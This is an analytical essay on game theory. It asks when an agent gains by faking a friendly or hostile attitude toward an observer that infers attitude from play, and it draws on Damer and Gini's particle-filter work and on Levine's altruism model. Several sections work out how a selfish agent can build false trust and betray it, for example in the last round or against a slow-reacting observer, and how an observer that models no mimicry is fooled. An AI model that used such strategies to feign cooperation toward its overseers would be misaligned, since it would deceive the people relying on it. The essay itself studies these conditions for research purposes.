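# Can an agent gain by faking its attitude to an opponent that infers attitude from play?

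## What attitude is and why an agent might fake it

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In its textbook form, each player cares only about its own payoff. Real players often care about the other side's payoff too, kindly or spitefully. *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation* (Damer and Gini, 2008) calls the weight a player gives to the other's payoff its attitude. An opponent usually has to infer this attitude from the player's moves, and a player that knows this can choose moves that make it look friendlier or more hostile than it is.

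An example from Damer and Gini shows why an agent might fake its attitude. Two players can each give up one dollar so that the other receives two. If both give, each ends up a dollar ahead. Suppose they meet every day, and one of them, the observer, gives as long as it believes the other player cares about it. The other player, the agent, cares only about its own money. If the agent never gives, the observer soon stops giving, and neither gains anything after that. If the agent gives for a while, the observer may conclude that the agent cares about it and keep giving. The agent then earns one dollar on each day that both give and two dollars on each day that only the observer gives.

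### Attitude and the modified game

Call the agent A and the observer B, and write UA and UB for their payoffs, the numbers that measure how well each of them does. Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, defines the agent's modified payoff as

U′A = UA + αA · UB

where αA is the agent's attitude. The observer's modified payoff has the same form with the letters swapped. Applying the formula to every possible outcome turns the original game into a modified game. The players choose their moves by the modified game and then collect the payoffs of the original one, so the yardstick for any pretence is UA, what the agent really gets, whatever attitude it acted on.

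An agent with an attitude of 1 values the observer's payoff as much as its own. At 0 it ignores the observer's payoff, and at −1 it counts each unit the observer gains as a unit lost, so it cares only about the difference between their payoffs. If both players have an attitude of 1, their modified payoffs are identical (both equal UA + UB) and they only have to coordinate. If both have an attitude of −1, the modified payoffs sum to zero, so any game becomes a pure contest, even if the original allowed mutual gain. In the dollar example, giving costs a player $1 and brings the other $2, so a player gives if 2α ≥ 1, which means an attitude α of at least 1/2.

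The formula comes from attempts to explain human behavior. In *An Altruism Parameter for Prisoner's Dilemma*, Brew (1973) multiplied the opponent's payoffs by such a factor and added them to the player's own. Damer and Gini credit Frohlich (1974), *Self-Interest or Altruism, What Difference?*, as the source of their model. Frohlich applied a formal model of altruism to allies who share a burden and showed that altruism reduces their disagreements but does not remove them.

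Damer and Gini (2010), in *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games*, recount that Frohlich also fixed a circularity in an earlier proposal. Valavanis had proposed in 1958 that a player could care about the other's satisfaction, which might itself include care for the first player. If two players have an attitude of 1 and positive payoffs, this has no solution, because each would have to be more satisfied than the other. Frohlich instead put the weight on what the other player receives (UB in the formula, rather than U′B). Fitzgerald (1975), in *Self-Interest or Altruism*, added that altruism can itself cause conflict, in "a contest in beneficence". Damer and Gini therefore limit attitude to at most 1, because above that each player may fight to make the other accept the larger share.

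Psychologists study nearly the same quantity, which they call social value orientation. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini treat the two as equivalent, except that psychologists express the balance between one's own payoff and the other's as an angle.

Damer and Gini changed the model's purpose. In *Cooperation between Self-Interested Agents in Normal Form Games*, Damer (2011) describes using it in a "prescriptive rather than descriptive manner", meaning that a program uses it to work out which move in an unfamiliar game is the kind one. Their test bed consists of randomly generated games with 16 moves for each player and payoffs between 0 and 1, and no move is labelled "cooperate" or anything similar. Damer reports that when both players know each other's attitudes, moving from indifference to an attitude of .2 on both sides raises the average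 payoff from .80 to .87, and an attitude of 1 on both sides raises it to .90. So even a program designed only to score highly has reason to act on a positive attitude, provided that its opponent does too. Calling this an attitude stretches the word a little, because a person's attitude is something like a feeling, while a program's is a setting that it can change between rounds. That makes it harder to say what counts as faking one.

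### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A payoff matrix lists what each player gets for every combination of moves. A best response is a choice that no alternative beats, given the other player's choice. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice, which may be a set of probabilities over moves, is a best response to the other's. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round; in Damer and Gini's version, the payoffs change every round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value now of one unit of payoff received in the next round. At δ = .9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. An agent with a low δ gains little from building a good reputation, because it gives up payoff now for benefits that come later.

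The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known game in which self-interest and mutual benefit come apart. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs in Damer's version are these:

| | Observer cooperates | Observer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 3, observer 3 | agent 0, observer 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, observer 0 | agent 1, observer 1 |

An agent with an attitude of 0 defects whatever it expects the observer to do, since defecting gives it 5 instead of 3 if the observer cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the observer defects. The observer has the same payoffs, and in the only Nash equilibrium each gets 1, though both would get 3 if they cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* records a common view that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

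Now give the agent an attitude α. If it expects the observer to cooperate, its modified payoff is 3 + 3α for cooperating and 5 for defecting. It cooperates if

3 + 3α ≥ 5, that is, α ≥ 2/3.

If it expects the observer to defect, it compares 5α with 1 + α and cooperates if

5α ≥ 1 + α, that is, α ≥ 1/4.

At exact equality, the agent is indifferent. Each threshold is what the agent gives up by cooperating divided by what the observer gains. Against a cooperator, the agent loses 2 by cooperating and the observer gains 3. Against a defector, the agent loses only 1 and the observer gains 4, so the agent needs less goodwill to cooperate.

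A player with an attitude between 1/4 and 2/3, such as .5, cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator. This looks perverse because fairness and desert play no part in the formula: a unit of payoff to the other player counts the same whether or not that player has behaved well. (Two such players are in effect playing Chicken, a game in which each wants the other to give way.) Damer and Gini mention only the upper threshold, and conclude that moves in this game cannot distinguish a hostile player from one with an attitude of .5. That is right for players who expect cooperation, but a player at .5 who expects defection would cooperate, and so reveal that it isn't hostile.

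### Holding, announcing and showing an attitude

An agent holds an attitude if it actually uses that attitude to choose its moves. It can also announce an attitude, or show one by making the moves that a player with that attitude would make. Faking is possible because the attitudes an agent holds, announces and shows can differ.

Announcements are nearly worthless here. Damer and Gini simulated what happens when an indifferent player declares an attitude before the game and the opponent believes it. Claiming to be friendly raised the indifferent player's payoff at the opponent's expense. Since the selfish have as much reason to make the claim as the kind, a sensible observer learns nothing from it and has to go by moves. (Damer and Gini's programs do this with a statistical method, the particle filter.)

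Moves are better evidence because they can require an agent to give up some of its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an indifferent agent gives up 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 by cooperating with a defector. But the sacrifice varies from game to game, and a pretender can exploit that. In some games the selfish move is also the kind one. Damer lists finding moves that look heavily cooperative but require no sacrifice among the ways to take advantage of a kind opponent. Damer also concedes that the model cannot detect an opponent that cooperates when the stakes (the size of the payoffs in one round compared with other rounds) are low and stops when they are high.

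What does the agent gain if the observer misreads it? The observer in the dollar example was a reciprocator, a player that sets its own attitude by its estimate of the other's. Damer and Gini give the rule an exact form:

αB = belief + R

where the belief is the observer's estimate of the agent's attitude and R is a small bonus, .1 in their experiments. The bonus is there because two players who merely matched each other would both wait for the other to begin. If the result falls below 0 or above 1, the observer uses 0 or 1 instead. It does not go below 0 because taking revenge would reduce its own payoff.

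Suppose this observer plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent that always defects. If the observer believes that the agent's attitude is 0, its own attitude is .1, which is under both thresholds, so it defects and the agent gets 1. If it believes that the agent's attitude is .2, its own is .3, which is above 1/4, so it cooperates even though it expects the agent to defect, and the agent gets 5. A small error in the observer's belief therefore gains the agent 4 points a round. The agent would have to create that error through its play in other games, because players with attitudes of 0 and .2 make the same moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

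An agent can also gain from a reciprocator without faking anything. Damer points out that the agent can ignore the reciprocator's overtures and still do slightly better than it would against an indifferent opponent, without giving anything up. Faking is worthwhile only if it gains the agent more than this.

### Deception and commitment

A selfish agent can also adopt a friendly attitude for real when holding it pays. Damer found that when the opponent's attitude is positive and both players know each other's attitudes, an agent earns more on average with an attitude of .1 than with an attitude of 0. His explanation is that the opponent can then aim for an outcome that is good for both, confident that the agent will not spoil it to get a slightly better result for itself.

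In an invented example, the observer can play safe, which gives each player .50, or let the agent choose between two outcomes. The first pays the agent .90 and the observer .85. The second pays the agent .92 and the observer .10. An agent with an attitude of 0 would take the second. An observer that knows this and is only mildly friendly plays safe, so the agent gets .50. An agent with an attitude of .1 values the first outcome at .985 and the second at .93, so it would take the first. The observer then does better by letting it choose, and the agent gets .90.

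That is commitment, where the observer's estimate is correct and both players gain. Deception would mean getting the observer to believe the agent's attitude is .1, then acting on an attitude of 0 and taking the payoff of .92. The deceiver would get .02 more than the committed agent, and the observer would lose .75. The gain from deception can be much larger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deceiver gets 5 instead of 3.

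Damer's finding has limits. It is an average over 1,000 games, and a single game can look quite different. Raising the attitude above .1 also lowers the agent's payoff slightly. According to Damer, the advantage disappears in games with few moves, where the more selfish player does better. Still, the finding means that an agent tempted to fake friendliness should compare faking it with being friendly, as well as with being openly selfish.

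An observer can't easily tell a committed agent from a pretender, because both make the same moves for as long as friendly play serves the pretender. Their moves differ in a round where the friendly move lowers the agent's own payoff and nothing later depends on it. An agent that really holds an attitude of 1 still makes that move if the other player gains more than the agent loses. Damer and Gini make much the same distinction between an agent that wants its opponent to do well and a self-interested one that makes a sacrifice because it expects a return.

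Misrepresentation means choosing moves so that the observer's estimate of the agent's attitude is wrong. It need not hurt anyone. An indifferent agent that gives its dollar every day for as long as the observer does the same may mislead the observer about its motives for years without costing the observer any money. Misrepresentation becomes harmful when the agent finds a round in which it can profit from the observer's false belief.

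An agent can pretend to be friendlier or more hostile than it is. Seeming friendlier can help it in two ways, because a reciprocator becomes kinder to it and any observer that plans around its likely moves will plan for kind ones. Seeming more hostile can help only in the second way, since a reciprocator won't be kind to an agent it thinks is hostile. The agent then gains only if the observer expects harsh play and gives way. Either pretence may reduce the agent's payoff while it builds the false impression, and the benefit may come late, discounted by δ, or not at all. The question is when either pretence earns the agent more of its own payoff over all the rounds than playing its true attitude openly or actually changing that attitude.

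## How an observer reads attitude from moves

An observer infers an agent's attitude by starting with a theory of how players with different attitudes would move, then shifting its belief towards the attitudes that make the agent's actual moves likely. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) applies the same approach to people. It inverts a model of how values produce choices to get a model of how one person infers another's values. The result depends on the theory as much as on the moves, so two observers with different theories can watch the same play and end up with very different beliefs.

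### Three cooperative moves

Suppose there are only two types of agent, friendly and indifferent. (A type is a player's private characteristics, over which the other player holds probabilities.) Before play starts, the observer puts the probability that the agent is friendly at .2. It expects a friendly agent to cooperate 90% of the time. The agent then cooperates three times running. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

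P(friendly) = (.2 × .9³) / (.2 × .9³ + .8 × q³)

where q is how often the observer thinks an indifferent agent cooperates. A naive observer reads moves as sincere, so it expects an indifferent agent to act indifferent, say q = .1. A suspicious observer allows for mimicry, in which an indifferent agent plays as a friendly one would in order to be taken for it. It might set q at .8.

| Cooperative moves seen | Naive observer (q = .1) | Suspicious observer (q = .8) |
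|---|---|---|
| 0 | .20 | .20 |
| 1 | .69 | .22 |
| 2 | .95 | .24 |
| 3 | .995 | .26 |

These probabilities are the agent's reputation for friendliness. After three moves the naive observer is nearly certain, and the suspicious one has barely moved.

Each cooperative move multiplies the odds that the agent is friendly by .9/q, which is 9 for the naive observer and 1.125 for the suspicious one. The suspicious observer needs 12 cooperative moves before it thinks friendliness more likely than not, and 56 to become as sure as the naive observer is after three. A defection also sets the agent back further with the suspicious observer. It halves the odds, and the agent needs about six cooperative moves to restore them, while with the naive observer one cooperative move exactly offsets a defection.

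Which observer is right depends on how often indifferent agents cooperate. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with no later interaction, they never do, and q = .1 is if anything too high. If the move affects how they are treated later, they have a reason to cooperate, and the naive observer is badly wrong. People seem to expect observers to be somewhat suspicious. In an economic game with 87 participants, *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) found that players changed their strategies depending on whether observers could see that they were playing for reputation.

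### The particle filter

Inferring attitude is harder in *Achieving Cooperation in a Minimally Constrained Environment* (Damer and Gini, 2008), because attitude can take any value and moves aren't labelled as cooperative or uncooperative. In each round, both players see all the payoffs of a new random game with 16 moves each, choose at the same time, and then learn what the other chose. They never play the same game twice. Damer and Gini point out that this setup rules out two familiar methods. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, requires knowing which moves are cooperative. Fictitious play, which predicts a player's next move from how often they have made each move before, only works when the same game is repeated.

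The agent chooses its move without knowing the observer's, so the outcome is a poor guide to what the agent intended. For this reason, Damer rejects calling the agent friendly whenever the observer does well.

The observer therefore has to reconstruct the agent's choice, which requires three things it can't see: the agent's attitude, the agent's belief about the observer's attitude, and how the agent picks among equilibria. The agent's belief matters because a player plans differently against a friend and an enemy. Damer and Gini report that games of this kind usually have about eight Nash equilibria, and a player may aim for any of them. Their program finds equilibria with the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which can reach different ones from different starting numbers, so they use the starting number to represent a player's way of choosing.

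No simple formula updates all three at once, but a computer can calculate how likely each move was given particular values for them. Damer and Gini therefore use a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many weighted guesses.

1. The observer draws 400 guesses, called particles. Each describes one possible agent completely, with an attitude, a belief and a starting number. The attitudes and beliefs come from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every particle starts with the same weight, 1/400.
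2. After a round, the observer takes each particle in turn, builds the modified game that such an agent would have had in mind, solves it, and reads off the probability that this agent would have made the move it saw.
3. It multiplies the particle's weight by that probability. If one particle gave the move a probability of .6 and another gave it .1, the first gains sixfold on the second. A particle that gave the move no chance drops to zero.
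4. It checks how many particles still matter by computing 1/Σw², where the w are the weights, scaled to add up to 1. With 400 equal weights the result is 400. If 100 particles share all the weight equally, it is 100.
5. When this number falls below 200, the observer draws a new set of 400, picking heavy particles more often, and adds random noise to their attitudes and beliefs. It also gives some of them a new starting number. It accepts a new particle with a probability equal to the one that particle gives the observed move.

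Without the noise, redrawing would achieve nothing, because fifty copies of one guess carry no more information than one guess with fifty times the weight. The standard deviation of the noise is 400^(−1/6), or about 37%, of the spread among the current particles, so the search is wide while the particles are far apart and narrows as they converge.

Damer and Gini (2011), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested the filter on stationary opponents, whose attitude, belief and way of choosing equilibria stay fixed. Over 100 sequences of 100 games, its predictions of the opponent's moves became very accurate after 15 to 20 games. After 10 to 20 games, an observer that made the best response to those predictions was earning close to the most it could have earned with full knowledge. Some learning programs need hundreds or thousands of rounds of a single repeated game, so this is quick for a program, but Damer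 and Gini concede that people can usually tell someone's intentions from a few interactions.

The test was easy, though. The opponents chose their moves by the modified game, as the observer assumed, and the ways of choosing equilibria that the observer considered always included the right one. The filter still failed to find the right one about 12% of the time.

Each particle describes a player that acts on its attitude, and none describes an indifferent player copying a friendly one, so an agent can deceive the filter. If an indifferent agent plays every game exactly as an agent with an attitude of .5 would, the filter's estimate will settle near .5. In that sense the filter is a naive observer. Damer acknowledges that the method will fail to learn any strategy it doesn't include, and adds that including a particular one is easy.

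Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, instead infer friendliness from how the other side reacts to one's own strategy. In their example, a player faces a slot machine with two arms, and in each of 1,000 rounds the machine places a reward behind one of them. The player either picks arms at random or pulls each arm 500 times in a fixed order. Both strategies use each arm about half the time, so an indifferent machine gives the same average reward for either. A friendly machine can use the fixed order to put the reward behind the arm the player will pull, and a hostile one can put it behind the other. Under Ortega and Legg's formula and chosen settings, the predictable player averages about .72 per round with the friendly machine and .28 with a mildly hostile one, compared with .50 for random play. The observer can run this test without a theory of the other side's payoffs,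 but has to make itself predictable to a possible enemy. An agent faking friendliness would also pass if it helped until the test ended.

### From estimate to treatment

The observer's estimate affects the agent only through how the observer acts on it. Damer and Gini's reciprocator sets its own attitude by adding 0.1 to its estimate of the other player's attitude, keeping the result between 0 and 1. When two reciprocators meet, each aims to be slightly kinder than the other, so both attitudes rise. In Damer and Gini's simulations, they took about 30 games to reach payoffs roughly equal to those of two fully cooperative players. A larger bonus would get them there sooner.

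After predicting the agent's move, the reciprocator plays its part in an equilibrium of the modified game instead of the best reply to the predicted move. It does this so that its own move signals goodwill. Damer finds this effective but wasteful, because the reciprocator discards its prediction.

For estimates between −.1 and .9, any error in the observer's estimate of the agent's attitude changes the observer's own attitude by the same amount. If the observer overestimates by .3, its own attitude is .3 higher than it would otherwise be. At an estimate of .9 the observer's attitude is already 1, so the agent gains no kinder treatment by seeming friendlier. Below −.1 the observer's attitude is 0, however hostile the agent seems.

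The rule also doesn't account for how sure the observer is. It uses a single number, which in the first version was the average attitude of the particles, so it treats an estimate of .5 after two games the same as one after two hundred. Damer and Gini suggest taking certainty into account as a possible improvement. They also note that the reciprocator never concludes that cooperation is impossible, and keeps trying to be nicer than a hostile opponent even when there is good reason to think the opponent won't change.

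Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, also think reciprocity should rest on inference. They consider rules such as tit-for-tat inflexible because such rules include no way to infer what is in another player's mind, and they propose a model called the Bayesian Reciprocator.

Do people reciprocate estimated attitudes too? Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, built a model in which they do. Each person has a fixed disposition a, between −1 and 1, which others can't see. For two players, the observer's attitude to the agent is

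αB = (aB + λ · aA) / (1 + λ)

where aB is the observer's own disposition, aA is what it believes the agent's disposition to be, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much that belief matters. At λ = 0 the observer treats everybody alike. The higher λ is, the more its attitude rises and falls with the other player's apparent altruism.

Levine fitted the model to the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other accepts the remainder or rejects the deal, leaving both with nothing. He used data from the last of ten rounds in experiments by Roth and colleagues in four countries. With demands grouped into whole dollars, 28% of first players demanded $5, 52% demanded $6 and 20% demanded $7. Second players accepted all the $5 demands, 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the $7 demands. Levine took the three groups to be altruistic, normal and spiteful people and settled on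 λ = .45. The last three columns of the table below follow from his formula.

| Type | Share of people | Disposition | Attitude to someone believed altruistic | Attitude to someone believed normal | Attitude to someone believed spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | .29 | .29 | .13 | −.08 |
| Normal | 52% | −.22 | −.06 | −.22 | −.43 |
| Spiteful | 20% | −.90 | −.53 | −.69 | −.90 |

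Even an altruistic person is slightly hostile to someone who seems spiteful.

Levine argues that λ is needed to explain the data. On his reading of the acceptance rates, normal players must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand. If their attitude didn't depend on their opponent, then 3 + 7α = 0, so α = −3/7. But a player that spiteful should demand $7 when moving first, because after allowing for the chance of rejection, the $7 demand has a modified payoff of 3.71 and the $6 demand only 3.43. Yet normal players are by definition the ones who demanded $6. A λ above 0 removes this contradiction, because a $7 demand marks the first player as spiteful, and a normal player, whose disposition is only −.22, responds with an attitude of −.43.

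The data determine these numbers only loosely. Levine shows that the ultimatum data allow any λ from about .22 to .58 at the widest, and says he chose his values "somewhat arbitrarily" within that range. The .29 comes from another experiment, the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a growing pot or pass. At the last move, a player could take $3.20 and leave $.80, or take $1.60 and give the other player $6.40. Eighteen percent gave the other player the $6.40. Levine assumed that altruists were indifferent between the two options, which puts their attitude at 1.60/5.60, or 2/7 (about .29).

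The earlier moves in the same game were a stricter test of Levine's model, because he had no numbers left to adjust to fit them. If his model were true, players would have given up about 1.5 cents each per game by playing as they did, compared with 14.5 cents if everyone were selfish. That is a good result for so simple a model. But it wrongly predicts that nobody will give money away in the dictator game, where one player decides whether to hand some to another. It also predicts far more spite than Van Huyck and colleagues found in a one-shot game with four players. Levine takes this as evidence that people retaliate for bad treatment itself, as well as for what it reveals about the other person.

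An agent gains less by faking friendliness to the people in Levine's model than to Damer and Gini's program. When their estimate of the agent rises by one unit, their attitude toward it rises by λ/(1 + λ), about .31, while the program's would rise by a full unit within its range. An agent that changes its reputation from spiteful to altruistic improves anyone's attitude toward it by about .37. That can still be worth having. A normal person is close to refusing $3 out of $10 from someone who seems spiteful, but would clearly accept it from someone who had earned an altruistic reputation in other games and kept it. A referee suggested testing this by announcing how players had behaved in a dictator game before they played the ultimatum game. Under Levine's theory, the ungenerous players should then get poor offers.

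Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, proposes instead that people get angry when others reveal that their altruism is below some minimum. He claims to explain the ultimatum and dictator results with more plausible numbers than Levine's. If he is right, an agent faking altruism only has to appear to meet the minimum to avoid anger, whereas in Levine's model every bit of apparent altruism helps.

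### What moves cannot show

An observer can misjudge an agent that isn't trying to deceive it, most simply because many attitudes lead to the same move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all attitudes below 2/3 look alike when the agent expects cooperation, so watching more rounds doesn't help. Watching games with different exchange rates does. Suppose an agent gives up $1 when the other player would receive $4, but refuses when the other would receive $2. Its attitude must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Other exchange rates can narrow that range further, so a series of different games can reveal more than one game repeated.

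These gifts are easy to read because what the giver loses and the receiver gains don't depend on what the other player does. Damer and Gini tried random games with the same property, in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, and the filter found the attitude very quickly. It couldn't learn the agent's belief or method of choosing equilibria, since neither affected the agent's moves.

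Attitude is harder to infer in games with few moves. When each player had only two moves, the filter predicted moves very well but estimated attitude and belief poorly. With so few options, one move is often best for a player at almost any attitude. With 32 moves, the estimates were good but the predictions were worse, and the computation became prohibitively slow. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the observer knows the agent's attitude. An observer can predict correctly for many rounds and discover its mistake only in a game where the remaining candidate attitudes would lead to different moves.

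Strongly correlated payoffs also hide attitude. If both players always receive the same amount, the agent's modified payoff is (1 + α) · UA, which ranks the outcomes the same way for every attitude above −1, so a spiteful agent can look helpful. If the two payoffs always add up to a constant c, the modified payoff is (1 − α) · UA + αc, which ranks the outcomes the same way for every attitude below 1, so a kind agent can look ruthless. Damer and Gini varied the correlation between these extremes and found that attitude and belief were harder to learn when the correlation was stronger, especially when it was negative, though the predictions again stayed good.

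Competition among many people can have a similar effect. Levine analyses a market in which nine buyers bid for one object worth $10 to any of them. A buyer who bids low doesn't stop the sale, so the seller and the other buyers still collect the full $10 between them. If the other bids don't depend on altruism and the seller always sells, an altruist and a spiteful person therefore rank their possible bids in the same order, and an observer can't tell them apart by their bids. With the fitted values, Levine's ultimatum model also allows an equilibrium in which all three types demand $7 and another in which all demand $8. In both, the second player learns nothing about the first player's type from the demand.

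An observer that mistakes what the agent believes can also judge it to be much kinder or colder than it is, even when the agent isn't faking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with an attitude of .5 cooperates if it expects the observer to defect. An observer that thinks the agent expected cooperation will conclude that the agent's attitude is at least 2/3. If the same agent expects cooperation, it defects, and an observer that thinks it expected defection will conclude that its attitude is 1/4 or less.

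Damer and Gini simulated games in which both players make such mistakes. They found that if each player assumes the other is indifferent, cooperation becomes impossible, because neither benefits when the other grows kinder. If each assumes the other shares its own attitude, they do slightly worse than if both had held the lower of the two attitudes. Small random errors in otherwise correct beliefs do much less harm and leave most of the gain from cooperation intact. But cooperation fails when each player picks an equilibrium at random, even if both know each other's attitudes.

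When players are hostile to each other, it is especially hard to infer how a player chooses among equilibria. Hostile players randomize to keep each other guessing, so the observer struggles to tell deliberate unpredictability from an error in its own model. When players are friendly, small changes in attitude don't alter behavior, so the filter can't determine the exact values of attitude and belief when both are near 1. For such an agent, the error hardly matters until it plays a game where the exact values affect its moves.

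How far a player thinks ahead can also mislead an observer. According to *Inferring Hidden Motives*, two people with the same preferences will choose differently in games with several steps if one reasons further ahead, so an observer that ignores this may mistake a difference in foresight for a difference in kindness. *Inferring Hidden Motives* also argues that foresight and kindness leave different patterns in such games, so an observer that models both can infer both.

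A single number may not describe a person's attitude. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a survey of models of social preferences, concludes that models based only on what each person receives explain many experiments well but predict correlations between different behaviors that the data don't show. Someone who is generous in one kind of game may not be generous in another, so an observer that applies its estimate from the first game to the second can be wrong even if it interpreted every move correctly.

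## When it pays to seem friendly: the gain from being believed and the cost of acting the part

An agent that pretends to be friendlier than it is must weigh what it gains from being believed against what it gives up by acting friendly. Damer and Gini's simulations measure the gain, under conditions very favorable to a liar. They don't measure what the agent gives up, which in most cases determines whether faking is worthwhile.

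### What kindness is worth when attitudes are known

The baseline is play in which both players know each other's attitudes, so neither can pretend. In Damer's random games, the average payoff was .80 when both players had an attitude of 0, .87 when both had .2, and .90 when both had 1. An attitude of .2 on both sides therefore brought 70% of the improvement that full goodwill did. Damer and Gini call the region above .2 or .3 a plateau of cooperation because payoffs change little there.

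The agent's payoff depends mostly on the observer's attitude and less on its own. Against a hostile observer, the agent does badly whatever attitude it adopts. With a friendly observer, the agent earns a little more with an attitude of .1 than with an attitude of 0, because the observer can trust it not to spoil a good outcome. Damer found that this advantage disappears when the observer's attitude is above 1. Such an observer already sacrifices its own payoff to give the agent more, so a little goodwill from the agent makes few new outcomes possible.

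The plateau also depends on payoffs having a ceiling. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, an agent that already averages .90 can gain at most .10 more a round by cheating. When Damer and Gini instead drew the payoffs from a bell curve, which has no upper limit, the plateau disappeared, and they concluded that the temptation to defect would generally be stronger in such games. Damer's explanation is that players in these games can find outcomes that give the less generous player a larger share.

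### What a believed claim is worth

Damer and Gini simulated 1,000 games in which an indifferent player announced a false attitude and the other player believed it. They varied both the announced attitude and the believer's own attitude from −1 to 1. The indifferent player gained most by claiming an attitude of 1, and believing the claim nearly always lowered the other player's payoff.

The believer loses in these simulations because it chooses its move on the assumption that the liar cares about the believer's payoff, and the liar is free to act otherwise. The observer in the invented example with the safe move lost in the same way. The lie doesn't make the believer any kinder, because the believer's attitude doesn't respond to the claim. A reciprocator that believed the claim would also raise its own attitude, so it would probably lose more than these simulations suggest.

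Damer notes an exception when the believer is itself hostile. An indifferent player can occasionally do better by claiming to be hostile too and then playing something else. The believer may also benefit, because the lie keeps it from sacrificing its own payoff to harm the other player.

These results show only how much an agent gains from a claim when the observer simply believes it. The liar gives up nothing to be believed, and the observer never compares the claim with the liar's moves. Neither graph shows how much an agent could gain when the observer learns attitudes from moves.

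### Acting the part

When the observer goes by moves, the agent has to pay for the impression it makes. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the observer defects until it has seen the agent cooperate m times, and then cooperates for as long as the agent does. For the first m rounds, the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. After that it gets 3 a round instead of 1. In a game with no fixed end, cooperating throughout is worth 3δ^m/(1 − δ) and defecting throughout is worth 1/(1 − δ), so the agent should pay for the observer's trust if

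δ^m > 1/3.

At δ = .9 it can afford 10 of these rounds, and at δ = .95 it can afford 21.

This agent cares nothing about the observer, but if it fakes friendliness by cooperating in every round, it earns exactly what a sincere friend would earn. Any extra profit has to come from rounds in which it does something a friend wouldn't.

Suppose instead that the agent builds up trust to break it once. It gets 0 for m rounds, then 5 for a single defection, and then 1 a round forever, because the observer never trusts it again. Compared with defecting from the start, it loses 1 in each of the first m rounds and gains 4 once. Even without discounting, the agent gains overall only if m is 3 or less. An observer that takes four rounds to persuade therefore removes the gain from this strategy, at least if it reacts at once and the stakes stay the same.

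An agent gives up less payoff by acting friendly in random games with 16 moves. Damer and Gini found that in these games a positive attitude lowers an agent's payoff much less than a negative one does, and that an agent has no strong incentive to be selfish when its opponent is cooperating. An agent that has been acting friendly therefore gains little by turning selfish.

An agent can gain from an undeserved reputation for friendliness in four situations: when no rounds remain after the current one, when the observer is slow to change its mind, when one round matters far more than the others, and when a move looks kind but doesn't reduce the agent's own payoff.

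### The last round

In the final round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can defect against a trusting observer and get 5 instead of 3. The observer gets 0 instead of 3 and has no later round in which to respond. This is the safest betrayal, but it adds little in a long game. If the players meet 20 times and δ is .9, the extra 2 points at the end are worth .27 at the start, about 1% of the 26.35 that cooperating throughout is worth.

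An agent gains more from defecting at the end against a slow observer. If the observer needs five rounds to react, a patient agent can defect in all of the last five and gain 2 points in each.

When both players know the end date, a suspicious observer will expect the defection and may defect earlier itself. The agent does better if it alone knows that the relationship is about to end, like an employee who has privately accepted another job. If neither player knows the end date, the agent can't time its defection. A 10% chance that the game will stop after each round then has the same effect on its calculation as a discount factor of .9 in a game that never stops.

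### An observer that is slow to change its mind

Now take a game with no fixed end, in which the agent has an attitude of 0. The observer is already cooperating, but it defects for good once it has revised its estimate of the agent. Let k be the number of rounds in which the agent can defect while the observer still cooperates, including the first, so k = 1 means the observer responds in the next round.

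If the agent keeps cooperating, it gets 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it starts defecting, it gets 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that:

5(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ).

This is larger than 3/(1 − δ) if

δ^k < 1/2.

The agent gains from betrayal if k is at least 7 rounds at δ = .9, 14 at δ = .95, and 69 at δ = .99. Against an observer that responds in the next round, the agent gains only if δ is below 1/2, which would mean that it hardly cares about the future.

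The calculation also shows when the agent should defect. If nothing about the game or the observer changes, an agent that would gain from betrayal should betray immediately, since waiting only postpones the gain. So an agent that cooperates for a long time and then defects must have been waiting for something to change. Perhaps the game was about to end, the stakes had risen, or the agent's good record had made the observer slower to react.

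The 1/2 comes from the payoffs of this particular game, where the agent gains 2 a round by betraying the observer and loses 2 a round once the observer has found it out. If it gains g a round and later loses ℓ a round, the condition becomes

δ^k < g/(g + ℓ).

In the example with the safe move, an honest agent gets .90 a round, a deceiver gets .92, and an agent the observer no longer trusts gets .50, so g = .02 and ℓ = .40. To profit at δ = .95, the deceiver would need 60 rounds before the observer reacted, instead of 14. In Damer's random games, g can't average more than .10 when both players have been fully cooperative, because no payoff exceeds 1. If both then become indifferent, the agent's average falls from .90 to .80, so ℓ is also .10. Betrayal is therefore no more attractive there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and probably less so, since no agent could get 1 in every game.

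Damer and Gini's particle filter takes 10 to 20 games to learn to play well against a stranger. If it took as long to notice that a friend had turned selfish, an agent with δ = .95 would profit from betrayal if detection took about 20 games, but not if it took about 10.

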